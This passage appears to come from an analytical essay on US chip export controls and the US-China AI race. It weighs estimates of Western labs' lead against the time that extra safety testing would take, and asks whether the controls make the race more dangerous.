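By refusing the stockpile, Beijing may thus have set Chinese labs back one to three months. The actual delay could be longer, because H200s are good for training and companies could have linked them in large clusters on the mainland.

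Estimates of Western labs' current lead range from about three months to eight. Four months of extra safety tests would use up half of an eight-month lead, but would take a month longer than a three-month one. A lab cannot be sure how long its lead is, partly because it does not know what Chinese labs have built but not yet released. Planning for three months leaves little time for extra tests, but a lab that plans for eight risks being overtaken by a Chinese rival.

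The controls may also make the race more dangerous. If Chinese leaders believe Washington wants a permanent advantage, they have reason to hurry and less reason to agree on common safety limits. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and accused Washington of departing from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). But the ministry also asked for talks, and the threat alone does not show that Chinese labs have become less careful. Selling chips could also intensify the race, because labs have more reason to rush when they are almost level.

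A short lag weakens the case for the controls if it means that they gain little time and cause hostility. But nobody knows how long the lag would be without them. If Chinese labs would otherwise have caught up, the controls have achieved something even if the lead is only three months. Uncertainty about the lag adds to the danger whether or not the controls work, because each side may rush to stay ahead of a rival whose progress it overestimates.
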